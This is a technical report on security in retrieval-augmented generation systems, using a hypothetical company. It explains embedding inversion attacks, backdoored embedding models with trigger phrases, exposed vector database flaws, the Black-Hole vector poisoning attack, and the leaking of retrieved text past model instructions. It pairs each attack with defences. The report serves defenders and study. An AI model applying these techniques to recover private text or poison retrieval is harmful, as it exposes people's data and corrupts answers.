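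Chunking is therefore not a security control. It splits text regardless of content, so it can break up a safety warning as easily as a false claim, and attackers can adapt by writing shorter passages. Larger chunks slightly reduced Confundo's success rate by diluting the planted text, but operators choose chunk sizes for answer quality. Paraphrasing both the question and the retrieved chunks reduced the rate more, to 73%. Success rates stayed between 86% and 92% across several language models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded.

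Chunking can make a security test misleading. When a company tries an old attack on its own system and the attack fails, it may have failed only because of where the splitter happened to cut the text.

### Turning vectors back into text

The program next sends each chunk to the embedding model, which turns it into a vector. A person cannot read the text in this list of numbers, but an attacker can reconstruct it through embedding inversion. The attacker needs the vectors, for instance from a stolen backup of the database, and most methods also require querying the same embedding model. This is easy when the model is a commercial service that anyone can use for a fee.

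Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced Vec2Text, the method on which much later work builds. It looks for the text whose embedding lies closest to the stolen one:

$$\hat{x}=\underset{x}{\arg\max}\;\cos(\phi(x),e)$$

Here φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen vector. Nobody can try every possible text, so Vec2Text trains one language model to make a first guess from the vector and another to correct it. In each round, the attacker embeds the current guess. The corrector receives the guess, its vector, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a new guess.

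In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, had the right name but the wrong date and town. The second had the right year, the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched exactly.

Access to the embedding model does most of the work. After 50 rounds, a corrector that received the vector of each guess recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, while one without that feedback recovered 4.2%. Results also depend heavily on length. The best results came from a search that kept several candidate guesses in each round:

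| Embedding model | Length of text | Recovered exactly | Token overlap (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |

The 8% in the last row understates the leak, because most of the words are still recovered. In a test on clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with the patients' names replaced by invented ones, Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

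Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the first and last rows almost exactly. For the middle row they had only a model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered 4.8% of the 32-token texts. An attacker apparently needs an inversion model that suits the length of the stolen texts. The same model recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, although it hadn't been trained on passwords.

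Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, and a typical document chunk is that long or longer. Employees' questions are much shorter, so if Wexcombe keeps a log of query vectors, that log may be easier to invert than the knowledge base. It could contain questions about illness or pay.

Text can still be recovered from the embeddings of newer commercial models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which took about 61 hours on five GPUs. Ignoring capitalization, Vec2Text recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets on texts of 60 to 80 characters.

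A patient attacker could probably do better, because Elaasar and Lopes stopped after five corrections and kept only one guess at a time. Keeping several guesses had raised Morris and colleagues' result for GTR-base from 40.6% to 92.0%. The health figure, however, may overstate the leak. Many health prompts follow a pattern like "What are the symptoms of...", and the study has no control that separates what the vector reveals from what a language model could guess anyway. The figure is also weak evidence about recovery from real patient records.

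### Inversion with less access

Early attacks needed between 100,000 and 5 million training samples, according to *ALGEN* (2025), which presents a method that needs only a few. It aligns the victim's vectors with those of a model the attacker already has. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) does not require training a separate inversion model for each embedding model. It recovers the key meaning of a text but still has to query the embedding model. Zero2Text, a 2026 method summarised in *Embedding Inference Attack*, also needs those queries but does not need leaked pairs of text and vector.

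Keeping the name of the embedding model secret offers limited protection. *Embedding Inference Attack* shows how to identify it from the retrieved documents alone, without scores or ranks. The attacker indexes the same documents with each candidate model, sends a query to the victim's system and to every copy, and compares the sets of results:

$$J=\frac{|S_v\cap S_c|}{|S_v\cup S_c|}$$

S_v is the victim's set and S_c is the candidate's. J is 1 when the two sets match, and the attacker discards candidates with a lower value. Random strings and odd instructions can make good queries, because models' results differ most for text that resembles no document. The method requires a public document collection and a list of candidates that includes the right model. Wexcombe's wiki and personnel files are private, which makes the comparison much harder.

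Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did without the original model altogether. Their attacker has only vectors from an unknown model, plus a different embedding model to experiment with. The method, vec2vec, exploits the fact that embedding models arrange texts in similar patterns, so sentences that are close together in one model's space tend to be close in another's. It learns a translation F₁ into the known space and a translation F₂ back. With no matching pairs to learn from, it relies on indirect conditions, including

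$$F_2(F_1(u))\approx u,\qquad F_1(u_i)\cdot F_1(u_j)\approx u_i\cdot u_j$$

The first condition requires a vector to return to its starting point after a round trip. The second requires translation to preserve the relations between vectors. Another network classifies vectors as translated or real, and training continues until it has difficulty distinguishing them.

After translation, the attacker can use an inversion method made for the known model. Jha and colleagues extracted information from up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails. That figure is for the best pair of models. GPT-4o judged whether each reconstruction revealed anything, and a topic or a name could be enough. For example, a notice that an expense report was ready for approval came back as an "upcoming expense statement". The attack worked less well on medical records. When the two models came from different families, the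 attacker's ten best guesses included a correct disease for 9 to 36% of records, compared with at least 76% for someone who had the right model.

vec2vec also needs many vectors. With 10,000 from the unknown model, a translated vector landed closest to its true counterpart only 1% of the time. With 50,000 the figure was 81%. The email test used translators trained on a million vectors from each model, so it assumes a large theft. Wexcombe might have too few chunks to be worth attacking this way, but a hospital or a bank would have plenty.

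### What noise and encryption cost

An operator can add random noise to each vector before storing it:

$$\phi_{\text{noisy}}(x)=\phi(x)+\lambda\varepsilon$$

Each entry of the noise ε is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the noise's strength. Morris and colleagues found that at λ = 0.01, retrieval quality fell by about 2%, while the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its value without noise. At λ = 0.1, retrieval collapsed. On the MS MARCO search benchmark, the retrieval quality score was 0.647 without noise, 0.633 at λ = 0.01, and 0.000 at λ = 0.1.

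A little noise barely affects retrieval but disrupts inversion because the two use the vector differently. In a vector of length 1 with 768 entries, noise at λ = 0.01 moves the endpoint by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. Most of that movement is at right angles to the query, so the dot product with a query of length 1 changes by only about 0.01. Ranking uses only these dot products, while Vec2Text relies on the vector's exact position.

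Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, studied an attacker who, unlike the previous one, prepares for noise. The attacker estimates the noise level by embedding the same text repeatedly, and ten queries are enough to get within about 1%. A separate network, trained without clean vectors, then removes the noise from the stolen vectors before the inversion starts. This raised BLEU, a score for matching word sequences, by about 154% over Vec2Text on the same noisy vectors. An increase of that size would take a score of 10 to about 25, which is still a rough reconstruction. But the result shows that how well noise protects the text depends on the attacker's method.

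Noise is therefore a statistical safeguard, which operators can weaken by accident. If Wexcombe re-embedded its documents every month with fresh noise, a thief with several monthly backups could average out much of the noise.

Rounding each entry to 8 bits is simpler, and many databases already do it to save space. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding cut the reconstruction score from 59.1 to 19.0 on the ArguAna collection, with no loss in retrieval. On the short questions in the Quora collection, the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. Their inversion model was trained on unrounded vectors, so an attacker who trained on rounded ones would presumably recover more.

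Ordinary encryption of the database's disks and backups does not reduce retrieval quality, because the database decrypts the vectors before comparing them. It protects the vectors from a thief who takes a backup without the key, but not from an administrator or hosting company that can read the running system. Homomorphic encryption, which Mu and colleagues list among the defences for RAG, lets a server calculate with encrypted vectors it can't read. The ranking stays the same apart from small rounding errors, but computation is much slower.

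Applying a secret rotation to all the stored vectors would probably not protect them from a thief who has enough of them. The rotation leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, and vec2vec works from those relations alone, so the thief could treat the rotated vectors as the output of another unknown embedding model.

### An embedding model with a hidden trigger

Everything so far assumes an honest embedding model. Someone who controls the model's training, or can replace its file, can make it behave normally except when a chosen trigger phrase t appears:

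$$\phi'(x)\approx\begin{cases}\phi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ does not contain } t\\ v & \text{if } x \text{ contains } t\end{cases}$$

φ is the honest model, φ′ the tampered one, and v a vector close to the content the attacker wants to promote. Take the support agent's question again, with its embedding (1, 2, 2). The holiday calendar, at (2, −2, 1), scored 0 against it. Suppose a tampered model assigns (2, −2, 1) to every question that contains "urgent P40 fault". The calendar now scores 1, the disciplinary note 0.52, the forum post 0.19 and the page about the inlet valve 0.11. With k = 2 the retriever returns the calendar and the disciplinary note. It has done its arithmetic correctly, and nobody has changed a document. A real attacker would promote a page of their own instead of the calendar.

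The trigger phrase can also appear in a document. The tampered model would then place any chunk containing the phrase close to the questions staff ask most often, so a customer who knew the phrase could get a forum post into many answers.

An operator can run a second embedding model from an unrelated publisher and investigate questions for which the two models retrieve very different chunks. Disagreement is only statistical evidence of tampering, since models that haven't been tampered with also disagree. A permission filter in the database protects more firmly against disclosure, because it can withhold a disciplinary note from a support agent regardless of how the text was embedded.

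### What a verified model file proves

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists tampered weights, manipulated tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) and unsafe model code among the risks of downloading models. It recommends using signed files and loading them in an isolated environment. As with documents, checking a hash or signature detects whether someone altered or swapped the file after publication.

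Neither check shows how the model behaves. If the publisher, or someone who tampered with the publisher's training data, built in a hidden trigger, the file will still have a valid signature. The model can also score very well on ordinary benchmarks, because even ten thousand normal questions are unlikely to include an arbitrary phrase that the attacker chose.

Hashes can still tie test results to the model in use. Wexcombe could test one version, record the hashes of its weights, tokenizer and code, and refuse to load anything else. The operating system or the loading program can enforce that rule.

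This doesn't work for the embedding model that Wexcombe rents, because the supplier never hands over a file. Wexcombe could embed the same hundred sentences every day and compare the results with the previous day's. That would reveal most model changes, but not one that affects only texts containing the trigger.

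## The vector database: direct access, altered records and deletion

The ingestion program saves each chunk in the vector database as a record with four parts. For the forum post about resetting a P40, the record might look like this, with three numbers standing in for a real embedding:

| Part | Content | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Forum post 8812, version 1, chunk 1 | A later deletion may miss the record |
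| Vector | (2, 3, 6) | Different questions retrieve the chunk |
| Text | The advice to hold the reset button | The language model receives different advice |
| Metadata | Source, author, date, permitted readers | Different people can retrieve the chunk |

*Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a server stores and searches the records and other programs connect to it over the network. Wexcombe's assistant only needs to search. The ingestion program inserts, overwrites and deletes records, while administrators create accounts and change settings. Backup jobs copy the whole store to a file, and replication copies every change to other servers so that searches still work if one fails. A thief who can read a backup or a replica can therefore get every record without using the assistant.

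### What direct access gives an attacker

Wexcombe's assistant can limit its search according to which employee is asking. Someone who connects directly to the database with an account that has broad permissions avoids that limit. The cloud security company Orca Security points out that these databases store the original passages beside the vectors. That person can therefore read the text without having to reconstruct it from the vectors.

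Orca Security found an exposed database of a company's support tickets. Some tickets contained passwords that customers had sent to support staff, and the passwords still worked for those customers' accounts on other platforms. Wexcombe would run the same risk if it indexed its ticket queue.

With write access, an attacker can change the assistant's answers without going through the ingestion checks. UpGuard (2025), another security company, demonstrated this on Chroma, a popular open-source vector database. The company uploaded misleading documents, removed correct ones and replaced others with text that sent users to pages an attacker could control.

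### Databases open to the internet

Chroma doesn't require a login unless the operator turns on authentication. In November 2024, Trend Micro found about 240 Chroma servers open to anyone on the internet and only about 40 that required authentication. For Weaviate, an older product, it found over 70 open servers and just over 40 with authentication. In April 2025, UpGuard could reach 1,170 Chroma databases, 406 of which returned data without a login. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and mid-December 2025.

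Exposure has probably grown, but these counts measure different things. The last count covers every server seen over three and a half months, with no figure for how many required a login. Many open databases are only experiments. UpGuard found little unique data in most of the 406, although some held real material such as customer support chats.

Girnus and colleagues used a language model to classify a sample of the exposed documents, without human review. The model flagged personal and corporate data, plus a few dozen documents that looked like prompt injection attacks. The researchers advise taking these results "with a large pinch of salt". Their evidence on software versions is firmer. The most common version of Chroma was 0.6.3, released in January 2025.

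Internet scans can't count databases inside company networks. An attacker who takes over any employee's laptop may be able to read Wexcombe's database if it requires no login.

### Logins that did not cover every route

Some operators turned authentication on and were still exposed. Milvus, another open-source vector database, has one network port for normal use and a second for monitoring. According to OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the second port also accepted ordinary database commands without checking credentials. Anyone who could reach it could read and change data, create accounts and reset passwords. A debugging function on the same port had a predictable default password and might have allowed an attacker to write files to the server. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fix the flaws.

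Chroma's Python server checked credentials too late to stop strangers from running code on it. A client that creates a collection, a named group of records, can specify which embedding model to use. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, found that the server downloaded and loaded that model before checking whether the client had permission. Some models come with their own program code, so a stranger could publish a malicious model, name it in a request and have the server run its code before rejecting the request.

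GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) lists Chroma versions 1.0.0 and later as vulnerable. Tonglet found that 73% of the Chroma servers exposed to the internet ran those versions, but the share at risk must be lower, because the flaw doesn't affect Chroma's newer server, written in Rust. Tonglet's employer, HiddenLayer, first contacted Chroma in February 2026 and published in May, when version 1.5.8 still had no fix.

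A firewall that admits only the assistant, the ingestion program and the administrators' machines would have kept strangers away from both products. It works even if the database has an undiscovered flaw, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over one of the permitted machines.

### Keys for programs and encryption on disk

Programs log in to the database with service credentials, often a long secret called an API key. PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* describes a leak of such a key from AnythingLLM, an open-source application for building RAG systems. Versions before 1.10.0 revealed the key for the vector database Qdrant to anyone who requested a certain setup page. An attacker with that key could log in even if the database itself had no security flaws.

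Wexcombe can limit the damage by giving each program its own key with restricted permissions, if the database product supports them. The assistant's key should allow only searches, so that nobody could use it to rewrite a chunk if it leaked. The ingestion program's key needs write access, but not permission to create accounts or export the whole store.

Encrypting the disks doesn't protect records from someone with a leaked API key, because the database decrypts records for any request it accepts. Wexcombe has to store the decryption key for encrypted backups separately from the backups.

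When a company rents a database, the hosting company's administrators may also be able to reach its records. Antipov (2026) reported on 6 December, in *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку*, that attackers had gained administrative access to the cloud systems that serve Qdrant's customers. A customer can't stop that kind of intrusion by choosing better passwords. Wexcombe could run its own database for the personnel files, but it would then have to install the security updates itself.

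### The Black-Hole Attack

An attacker who can write vectors to the database doesn't need to know what people will ask. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents the Black-Hole Attack, which places vectors near the centre of the stored data, where they become close neighbours of many different questions.

To see why, scale every stored vector x_j to length 1 and let **c** be the average of all n of them. Let **h** be a planted vector of length 1 that points the same way as **c**. For a question with embedding **q**, also of length 1, the average similarity to the stored vectors is

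$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j=\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert\,(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out, so the length of **c** is less than 1. The planted vector therefore scores higher than the stored vectors do on average, as long as **q** · **h** is positive. In the four-chunk example from the start of the report, **c** has a length of 0.81. The stored vectors' average similarity to the support agent's question is 0.65. The planted vector scores 0.81 and ranks third, behind the forum post and the inlet valve page but ahead of the disciplinary note.

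To rank first, the planted vector must outscore every other vector, not just the average one. With three entries per vector, scores vary widely, and two of the four chunks still outscore it. With hundreds of entries, many small differences cancel out, so most scores lie close to the average and few stored vectors can match the planted one. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the chance that the centre was a vector's nearest neighbour stayed near 0 with 10 entries and reached 1 with 1,000. Almost no real texts have vectors near the centre, so planted vectors also have little competition there.

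A large knowledge base covers many topics, and its overall centre may be far from all of them. Adding 1% more vectors at that centre filled only about 30% of the top-ten places. The full attack groups the stored vectors into thousands of clusters and plants vectors at the centre of each. On three standard question collections with exact search, this filled 30 to 77% of the top-ten places, depending on the collection and the embedding model. At least one planted record appeared for 46 to 94% of questions. Approximate search gave similar results.

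Li and colleagues tested four versions, which require different access:

| Version | What the attacker needs | Share of top-ten places filled |
|---|---|---|
| Full export | Read all the vectors and write new ones | 53–77% with the embedding model Contriever |
| Partial export | Read 10% of the vectors and write new ones | 19–62% |
| Public questions | Use the same embedding model and write vectors | Over 30% on 10 of 14 collections, 98% at most |
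| Poisoned dataset | Publish ready-made vectors that the victim downloads | 71–76% |

The version of the attack based on public questions needs no stolen data. Questions resemble one another more than they resemble documents, so the centres of other people's questions are good places to plant vectors. On six collections, this version worked better than an attack using the victim's entire database. It was weak on the four collections where questions and documents had very similar embeddings.

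A customer on Wexcombe's forum can't carry out the first three versions, because the ingestion program gets each post's vector from the embedding supplier. An attacker would need a leaked key, an insider's access or a flaw like the one in Milvus to carry them out. Wexcombe can avoid the fourth by embedding any downloaded text itself and never importing ready-made vectors.

An operator who watches the record count should notice the attack, since planting 1% means adding 10,000 records to a store of a million. At 0.1%, the planted records filled 15 to 41% of the top-ten places. The damage to answers was serious but smaller than the retrieval figures suggest. In a complete RAG system, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on the HotpotQA collection and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue.

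### Finding planted vectors

Filters that inspect text are poorly suited to stopping this attack, because the attacker chooses the vector first and can then attach any text to it. Transforming the vectors works better but makes ordinary searches less accurate. One method subtracts the average from every vector and rescales the result. It cut the planted records' share of the top ten results to between 2 and 12%, but the system then found only 59 to 77% of the results it should have.

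Li and colleagues also tried using a sample of stored vectors as test queries and removing any record that came up unusually often. Against the full-export version, this reduced the planted share on HotpotQA from 77% to 7% and kept about 96% of the correct results. Against the public-questions version, the share fell only from 93% to 92%. The test rarely found those planted vectors because they were near questions, while the test queries came from documents.

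Embedding every text again replaces all the planted vectors, but Li and colleagues consider it too expensive to do often. A random sample would be enough to detect an attack of this size. If 1% of records have false vectors, the chance that 300 randomly chosen records include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Wexcombe could embed 300 stored texts again each week, compare the results with the stored vectors and investigate any mismatch too large to be a rounding difference. This check would almost certainly miss an attacker who altered a single record.

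### Checking the whole record

Suppose an insider changes the vector of the inlet valve page from (2, 2, 1) to (2, −2, 1). The page's similarity to the support agent's question falls from 0.89 to 0, so the agent no longer gets the warning to close the valve. Checking a hash of the text would not detect the change, because the text is the same.

Ordinary software faults can look much the same from outside. Xie and colleagues examined 1,671 accepted code changes (pull requests) meant to fix problems in 15 open-source vector databases, and confirmed 1,463 bugs. Of these, 57.3% were functional failures, such as inaccurate results or missing matches, and 15.1% were crashes. In one case, the search library Faiss returned "−1" instead of a record's identifier.

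These are reliability problems, and the study doesn't present them as security flaws. It counts repairs, so it can't show how often searches fail, and about half of the pull requests come from two products, Milvus and Vespa. But if the valve page disappears from the results, Wexcombe can't tell from that alone whether someone altered the record or the search software missed it.

A signature over the whole record would help to separate the two cases. At ingestion, the program computes

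$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{K}\big(\text{id},\ \text{version},\ H(\text{text}),\ H(\text{vector}),\ H(\text{metadata}),\ \text{encoder}\big)$$

H is a hash function and K is a private key that only the ingestion program holds. "Encoder" identifies the exact version of the embedding model. The database stores the signature σ with the record. Before a chunk enters the context, code in the assistant recomputes the hashes, checks σ with the matching public key and rejects the chunk if the check fails. An administrator who changes the vector or the permitted readers can't produce a valid signature for the altered record.

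Including the encoder version also guards against accidental mismatches, because the assistant can reject any record whose encoder differs from the one used for the question. If Wexcombe changes embedding models and converts only half the store, the old and new vectors may have the same number of entries, and the database will compare them without an error even though the scores are meaningless. Some databases rescale or round vectors when storing them, so the program has to sign the values the database will return.

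Checking records only when they are retrieved would still miss the altered valve page, because the assistant never retrieves it. Wexcombe also needs to check the entire store regularly against a list of current identifiers and versions, kept where database administrators can't edit it. That list would reveal missing records and old ones that someone had put back with their original, valid signatures. If every record passes and the page still doesn't appear, the fault is probably in the search.

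Even a valid signature doesn't prove that the vector came from the text, as the dishonest insider in *Signed but Steerable* showed. The weekly sample of 300 texts directly tests whether the vectors came from their texts.

### Following a deletion

If Wexcombe learns that the ten-second reset damages the pressure sensor and a moderator deletes the forum post, the assistant may still recommend the reset. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, reports an experiment in which a model still received a poisoned document after it had been withdrawn, because nobody had rebuilt the searchable copy.

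Deletion can fail at the first step because many ingestion programs request only new and changed items from a source, so they miss deleted forum posts. To find these, a program has to compare the forum's current list of posts with the list it has indexed.

Edits can leave old text behind too. If a wiki page was stored as five chunks and a shorter version produces three, a program that overwrites chunks by number leaves chunks 4 and 5 of the old page in the index. The program should delete every chunk with the old version number once the new ones are in place.

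The database often deletes a record in two stages. It first marks the record as deleted, so that searches skip it, and clears the data from disk later. A replica that hasn't received the change yet can still return the chunk. Wexcombe should confirm the deletion by looking up the document's identifier on every replica rather than searching for the text, because approximate search can miss a record that is still there.

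The assistant may also keep a cache of answers to common questions. If it saved the ten-second advice yesterday, it can repeat that answer today without searching the database. Each cached answer therefore needs a list of the documents it was based on, so that withdrawing one document removes the answer. Summaries, stored conversations and support tickets need the same list. A ticket that the assistant opened last week may contain the bad advice under a new identifier, and deleting the forum post won't remove that copy.

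Wexcombe can stop most of this quickly with a withdrawal list. Code outside the language model would check the list before using any chunk or cached answer and reject anything based on a withdrawn document. This works even if a replica is out of date, as long as the identifiers are correct. The list is enough for bad advice about pumps, but not for a personnel file that the company must erase, because the text is still on disk.

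Restoring a backup can bring back deleted records. If the database fails and Wexcombe restores last Sunday's copy, the forum post returns with it. Administrators have to store the withdrawal list separately and should apply it before they let anyone search the restored database.

Removing one record from an old backup is often impractical. A company can instead encrypt each month's backups with a different key and destroy the key when it no longer needs those backups, which makes every copy from that month unreadable. Wexcombe can't do this for the text it sent to its embedding supplier and its language model host. How long those companies keep the text depends on their contracts, and Wexcombe has no technical way to check that they have deleted it.

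## Permissions at retrieval time: users, groups and tenants

A similarity score measures how well a chunk matches a question, regardless of who is asking. To respect permissions, the system also needs the set A(u) of chunks that user u may read. The system must identify the user reliably, apply A(u) at the right moment and keep it up to date.

### Whose rights the search uses

Wexcombe's assistant logs in to the vector database with its own key, which can search every record. Unless the assistant passes on the signed-in employee's identity, the database can check only that key's permissions, and the assistant becomes a confused deputy.

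The same thing can happen during ingestion. The software company Trusted Family explains on its help pages that its product copies files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing platform, through a connection that can read whole drives. If SharePoint administrators restrict a subfolder to the finance team, the connection still reads it and can't determine which files the user who requested the copy is allowed to see.

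Amazon and Microsoft pass the user's identity to the search in different ways. With Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, the customer's application sends the user's email address, and the service filters the results to those that address is allowed to see. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* warns that this is "not a security boundary", because the service can't verify that the address belongs to the person asking. If a bug in Wexcombe's assistant attached the HR director's address to the support agent's question, the service would return personnel files.

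Azure AI Search can take the user's signed login token instead. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the service checks that the application may use the index, reads the user's identity from the token and builds the filter itself. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document if an application sent a valid service key but no user token, so omitting the token by mistake could have exposed the whole index. Since November 2025 the service has withheld protected documents in that case.

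Developers can still turn the filter off to investigate problems if their account has the Search Index Data Contributor role or a custom role with the same right. Wexcombe should therefore give its assistant only the weaker Reader role, which is enough for searching. With the Contributor role, the assistant could again use its own permissions to read everything.

The language model shouldn't handle the user's identity. If it writes the search request and fills in the user's name, someone could manipulate it into writing a different name. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes a design in which AWS validates the user's token before the request reaches the agent. The databases then receive the authorisation details and use them to limit what that user can see.

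### Separate stores or one shared index

A company that sells an assistant to several customers, or tenants, can keep their documents apart in four ways:

| Design | How it works | What one mistake can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Each tenant has its own database and key | One tenant's documents, if the program uses the wrong key |
| Separate namespaces | One database has a partition for each tenant, and every search names a partition | One tenant's documents, if the program names the wrong partition |
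| Filter within the search | Tenants share an index, and the database ranks only the chunks this user may read | Every tenant's documents, if the program omits the filter |
| Filter after the search | Tenants share an index, the database ranks all chunks, and the program removes the forbidden ones | Every tenant's documents, if the program skips the removal |

Namespaces cost less than separate databases, but one stolen key may give access to every namespace, as the previous section's account of direct database access implies. In either design, the program should take the tenant's name from the user's login, never from the text of the request.

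Separate stores suit tenants who share no documents. They work badly inside a company, where almost every document has a different set of readers. Each of Wexcombe's personnel files is open to human resources and one employee, so 400 employees would need 400 stores, and a search by human resources would have to query all of them. Wexcombe could reasonably put the personnel files in one database with a filter on readers, and the wiki and forum in another. Most questions about pumps would then not require a search of the personnel database.

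Researchers have also tried building permissions into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) reviews schemes that transform each group's vectors differently, for example by rotating them, so that a question matches only documents under the same policy. The search then needs no permission metadata. On its own, though, such a scheme looks like a statistical safeguard. A chunk from another group will normally score low, but no code blocks it, and it could still make the top k if the user's own group has few documents on the subject.

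### Five results, four of them forbidden

Suppose the support agent asks what happens if someone resets a P40 with the inlet valve open. In a shared index, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Chunk | May the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel note: warning to a technician who reset a P40 with the valve open | No |
| 2 | Personnel note: the technician's appeal | No |
| 3 | Wiki page: close the inlet valve before a reset | Yes |
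| 4 | Personnel note: outcome of the appeal | No |
| 5 | Personnel note: warning to a second technician | No |
| 6 | Wiki page: an open valve floods the pressure sensor | Yes |
| 7 | Wiki page: how to test a flooded sensor | Yes |
| 8 | Forum post on resetting a P40 | Yes |
| 9 | Wiki page: ordering a new sensor | Yes |

With k = 5, filtering after the search leaves only the chunk at rank 3. The language model can tell the agent to close the valve but can't answer the question. Filtering within the search returns ranks 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the model can explain that an open valve floods the sensor and how to test for damage. In the notation used earlier, with C for all the chunks, the two methods compute

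$$\text{after: } R_k(q)\cap A(u)\qquad\qquad \text{within: } \underset{S\subseteq C\cap A(u),\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{c\in S}\mathrm{sim}(q,c)$$

The first can return anything from zero to k chunks. The second returns k whenever the user has permission to read that many, at least with exact search.

A common fix is to fetch more chunks than needed and remove those the user may not read. If the user may read a fraction p of the index and permissions are unrelated to topic, fetching k/p chunks leaves about k. With k = 5 and p = 0.2, that means fetching 25. But permissions usually depend on topic. For a question about disciplinary procedure, the nearest 200 chunks might all be personnel notes the user may not read.

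The number of results can also reveal something about the forbidden files. Suppose the agent asks about one technician after another and gets five links for most names but only one for Reed. The missing four suggest that Reed's personnel file contains a lot about pumps and valves. A program that keeps fetching until it has five permitted chunks hides the count, but it takes longer for Reed, and the agent can time it. How much the agent could learn this way depends on how noisy the response times are. Filtering within the search removes the difference in counts and most of the reason for a difference in timing. It doesn't prevent a user from inferring forbidden information from the permitted text.

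Some databases accept a filter as part of the search request but apply it internally after an approximate search, so they can still return too few results. An engineer can check for this by comparing the results of a few narrowly filtered searches with those of an exact search. Microsoft also gives speed as a reason to filter inside the search, since the application doesn't have to load a large set of results and trim it.

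### Two medical prototypes

Chen, Tackman and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that filters documents after the search. It runs the vector search, checks the results against a database of who may open each document, removes those the user may not open and sends the rest to the language model, Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues call the system AC-RAG and use it as their representative example of access control for retrieved knowledge.

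GPT-4 wrote the test data, 40 patient profiles of 700 to 800 words. One class of user could read all of them and the other could read three. When a restricted user asked about the symptoms of two patients, the system described Mark Lee's, which the user was allowed to see, and suggested asking "User1", who had full access, about Lisa Nguyen's. The filter worked, since the model never received Nguyen's record, but the reply identified someone who could read it. A less specific refusal would have revealed less.

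Chen and colleagues gave examples of correct behaviour but no leak rate, and they acknowledge that their permission model and sample were very simple. Their published test questions all name a patient, which hides the weakness of filtering after retrieval. If a user who could read only 3 of the 40 profiles asked a general question, such as which patients have migraines, and permissions were unrelated to the ranking, the top five results would contain on average only 5 × 3/40 ≈ 0.4 profiles that the user could read.

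Chen and Taipalus moved the filter into the search in a follow-up paper, *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering* (2026). They indexed 16,412 medical questions and answers, each labelled with one of 16 types, such as symptoms, treatment or research. A user's role determines which types they may read. GPT-3.5 classifies the question, then code removes any type the role doesn't include, and the vector database Qdrant searches only the remaining types. This division of work is sensible because a wrong classification can make the results worse but can't add a forbidden type to the filter.

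On 500 questions, filtering raised context precision, a measure of how much of the retrieved text is relevant, from 0.89 to 0.95, and answer correctness from 0.49 to 0.56. The filter also narrows the search to the right topic, so these gains don't show that access control itself improves answers. One of the demonstrations seems to contradict the stated policy. The policy lists symptoms among the types of information that doctors can read and patients can't, but in the demonstration a patient receives an answer about symptoms and it is marked as allowed. Even a perfectly enforced filter can expose restricted text if the permissions table is wrong.

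### Why the model must not receive forbidden text

Filtering after the search can still enforce permissions, provided code removes the forbidden chunks before they enter the context. Sending them to the model with an instruction to keep them secret is not access control, because the model processes the instruction, the question and the secret as one stream of text, and no separate mechanism blocks the secret from the answer. Mu and colleagues conclude that permission rules can hardly constrain what a model generates once it has the context.

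*GraphSteal* (2026) tested an instruction not to share content retrieved from the knowledge base. The instruction suppressed some leaks, but carefully written prompts overrode it. Long retrieved passages may weaken such a rule further, because models tend to make poor use of text in the middle of a long context. A filter that searches the finished answer for forbidden sentences would also miss leaks, because the model can paraphrase or translate a disciplinary note, or answer "yes" when the agent asks whether Reed has had a warning.

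*SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) argues that most existing approaches overlook the risk of exposing access-controlled text directly to the generating model. Using an AI model to enforce permissions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *ARBITER* (2025), an AI-driven filter for role-based permissions, decided on queries with 85% accuracy, though some of its errors may have been needless refusals. Code that compares a user's identity with a list of readers doesn't make such misjudgments, and the comparison takes almost no computation.

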